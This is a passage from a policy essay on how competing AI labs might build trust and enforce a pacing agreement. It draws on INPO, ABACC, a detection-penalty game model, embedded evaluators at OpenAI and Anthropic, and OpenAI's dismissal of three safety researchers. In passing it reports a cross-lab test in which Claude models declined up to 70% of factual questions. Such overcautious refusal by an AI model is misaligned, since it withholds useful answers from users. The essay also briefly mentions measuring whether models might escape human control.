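About every two years, an INPO team spends two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who watch the operators and can recognize a shortcut because they run similar plants. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but it has long told chief executives at a private meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. INPO also collects reports of faults and sends warnings to all its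 members. Such a warning might have prevented the accident in Pennsylvania.

Peer pressure sometimes needed the backing of a regulator with the power to close a plant. INPO had criticized Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO followed with a scathing letter about Philadelphia Electric's management, and the company's chairman and president were both gone within months. This is roughly the punishment McGillivray and Smith recommend, since it fell on the leaders and left the company free to start again.

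Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, and utilities could save money by keeping their reactors running. Neither body caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in time. Acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid when workers discovered the damage in 2002.

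INPO's members cooperated mostly because of shared liability, the judgment of peers, insurance costs and a regulator in the background, so they had less need for personal trust. AI labs already share some of the liability, since one lab's accident can bring regulation on all of them. But OpenAI could use a weakness it found in Claude to win customers, while most of the utilities that founded INPO were local monopolies and could not use each other's weaknesses that way. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would also start without government oversight, so it would have no regulator like the NRC behind it.

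### How much checking is enough

ABACC mainly raises the chance of catching a cheat, while INPO also raises the penalty for being caught. We can estimate how much of each would be enough in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A lab there gets 5 by racing while its rival paces and 4 if both pace, so it does better by cheating. Suppose an inspector catches a cheat 25% of the time, and being caught lowers the cheat's payoff by 8. Cheating then yields 5 − 0.25 × 8 = 3 on average. That is less than 4, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

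A lab still needs some trust that its rival will pace, because if the rival races, pacing is worth 0 and racing is worth 2. Let *x* be the average value of cheating and *p* the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *xp* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 2/(6 − *x*). The table keeps the loss from being caught at 8 and changes only the chance of detection.

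| Chance of catching a cheat | Average value of cheating | Confidence in the rival that a lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | No amount is enough |
| 12.5% | 4 | 100% |
| 25% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 75% | −1 | 29% |

Better detection can therefore make up for a bad relationship. A leader who is only 50% sure that a rival will pace should still race if the chance of catching cheats is 25%, but should pace if that chance rises to 50%. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But penalties are limited, since a lab can't pay more than it has. If cheating on a pacing rival were worth 10 instead of 5, the penalty would have to be more than 24 to deter it at a 25% chance of detection.

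The table assumes that a lab is penalized only if its rival was keeping the deal, because two labs that have both cheated are unlikely to press charges. If a government fined every lab it caught racing, a lab whose rival races would get 2 − 2 = 0 from racing, the same as from pacing. Pacing would then never be the worse choice, so the labs would have to trust the government to enforce the rule evenly instead of trusting each other.

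False accusations make an agreement less attractive. If an inspector wrongly accuses an honest lab 5% of the time, with the same loss of 8, pacing together is worth 3.6 instead of 4, and the confidence a lab needs rises from 67% to 77%.

### Sharing warnings and swapping tests

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI labs have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The agreement is between the companies, so Google remained bound by it when DeepMind changed leaders.

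According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, very few details of how this sharing works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether members report their own embarrassing failures or only attacks by third parties. The forum doesn't grade its members as INPO does, and fear of antitrust law limits what they discuss.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's released models. Each company loosened some of its usual safeguards so the other could see how the underlying models behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better on many of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their error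 rate down but made them less useful. Each company published results that were unfavorable to some of its own models.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would continue to allow access for safety tests. This supports the idea that safety testing can continue even when relations between companies are poor.

But nothing obliged either company to repeat the tests, which covered only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organization, does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The point is still sound because a lab can run a dangerous model internally for months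 before it has anything to release.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are meant to see what happens before release. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

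Those terms are stricter than those METR had worked under before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared far more private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of AI speeding up AI research. An evaluator afraid of losing access might have left out that disagreement.

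OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet and that the company expects the relationships to deepen.

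Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He quotes a term in Apollo's agreement, which would matter a great deal in a dispute, that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security hole, but a rival would need to know sooner whether OpenAI has broken a promise to pace.

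Pacing would require quickly notifying competitors when a lab started a training run it had agreed not to start. These programs were not designed to do that, and their evaluators write long reports on risk instead. METR would be well placed to send such notices because it now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company would have to give it permission and trust it not to share its secrets with the other.

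In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an advanced model might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to using evaluators to certify that a model is safe, and it suggests that the 5% rate of false accusations in the earlier example is too low. The objection is weaker against using evaluators to enforce a speed limit, because they could check chip and electricity use to tell whether a large training run has begun, although a lab could still dispute which runs count.

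Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, though, a lab can send its examiners away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, partly for this reason. METR is small. It says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to give up the audit. Using evaluators may therefore make friendships between chief executives matter less, but friendships between evaluators and lab staff matter more.

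### Staff channels and the OpenAI dismissals

An emergency line between labs needs less administration than an inspectorate. Each company names on-call security and safety staff, authorizes them in advance to send certain warnings, and replaces them when they leave. The labs already have parts of this. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were talking to each other by late August 2026, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. But such channels work only if employees can use them without fearing for their jobs. That came into dispute in early October, when OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public.

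Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it and was trying to get several labs to commit to building only models whose reasoning humans can monitor. Jasmine Wang managed safety programs and had coined the term "pacing".

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which she could still see because IT had not removed access she once needed for recruiting.

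In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the company was still writing its rules on outside contact while the investigation was under way. They said that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

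OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest version of the company's side. In it, OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. METR declined to comment.

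The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers describe conversations that they say nobody put in writing. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to share information can still share more than the rules allow.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so the relationship survived the loss of the person who had handled it. But Apollo's terms include a list of pre-approved employees, which is the kind of restriction the researchers had warned about, whether or not their dismissal had anything to do with it.

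Either account is a reason to write the rules down. If OpenAI is right, its staff were passing on confidential material through a channel with unclear limits, and competitors would have cause to worry about their own secrets. If the researchers are right, a company can shut a channel by removing one employee. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. A written list of what an employee may share, with whom and on whose authority would protect both the company and the employee. Until such rules exist, a sensible engineer who spots a danger to another lab may consult a lawyer before warning that lab.

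### Conditional pledges, boards and laws

Labs can also reduce the risk of going first. For example, the five American frontier labs could each sign a pledge to slow down that takes effect only when all five have signed. A lab could then sign early without the risk of slowing down alone while the others hold out. Anthropic's readiness to slow down if the whole industry does is an informal pledge of this type.

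A conditional commitment is weak if it is unclear who decides whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival left that judgment to OpenAI. Conditions can also weaken safeguards. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in 2025, the company may relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, so one reckless lab could lead others to lower their standards. An outside evaluator could decide whether the conditions have been met, but a signed pledge between competitors would raise the antitrust problem again.

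Boards can hold a company to a commitment after the person who made it has left. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release whoever is chief executive, and the dismissed researchers sent their letter to it. But directors owe their duties to the company and its mission, not to a competitor that relied on the company's word. Anthropic is an exception because it is a public benefit corporation. If such a corporation is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the mission. A rival could quickly buy that much stock, but it would have a hard time winning because courts give directors a lot of room in striking that balance.

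A law applies to AI companies no matter who runs them, and they can comply without trusting one another. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers, though apparently not those who talk to an outside evaluator.

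The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would be close to zero in the calculation above. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for makers of general-purpose models, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate of sales, which is large enough to influence a decision. But neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a later legislature can weaken either.

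### Whether institutions need trusting founders

One objection is that people who distrust each other won't set up these institutions. ABACC seems to support this. Its inspectors arrived only after two presidents had spent three years showing each other their secret nuclear plants, and Altman and Amodei are unlikely to do anything similar.

But Argentina and Brazil had begun cooperating before Alfonsín and Sarney took office. Their military governments settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the following year. Alfonsín's first big gesture was also fairly safe. Argentina had announced in 1983 that Pilcaniyeu existed, so he would have lost little if Sarney had shown him nothing in return. The presidents started with steps that needed only a little trust, and each step gave them evidence that they could trust each other with the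 next.

INPO is a better answer to the objection because its founders acted out of fear. The AI labs' joint work in 2026 also followed an accident. Amodei and Altman could each promise to admit evaluators without trusting the other.

The objection is stronger for pacing. A lab that takes a first step toward a joint limit on speed could lose its place at the frontier, and there may be no low-risk step comparable to a tour of a plant that everyone knows about. The closest equivalent might be for two labs to let the same evaluator measure their computing use for a few months, without limiting it, so that both could learn whether the measurements were reliable before anything depended on them.

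Both labs would still have to trust the evaluator. Argentina and Brazil dealt with that by having the IAEA inspect alongside ABACC, and each lab could let its rival choose a second evaluator to repeat some of the measurements there.
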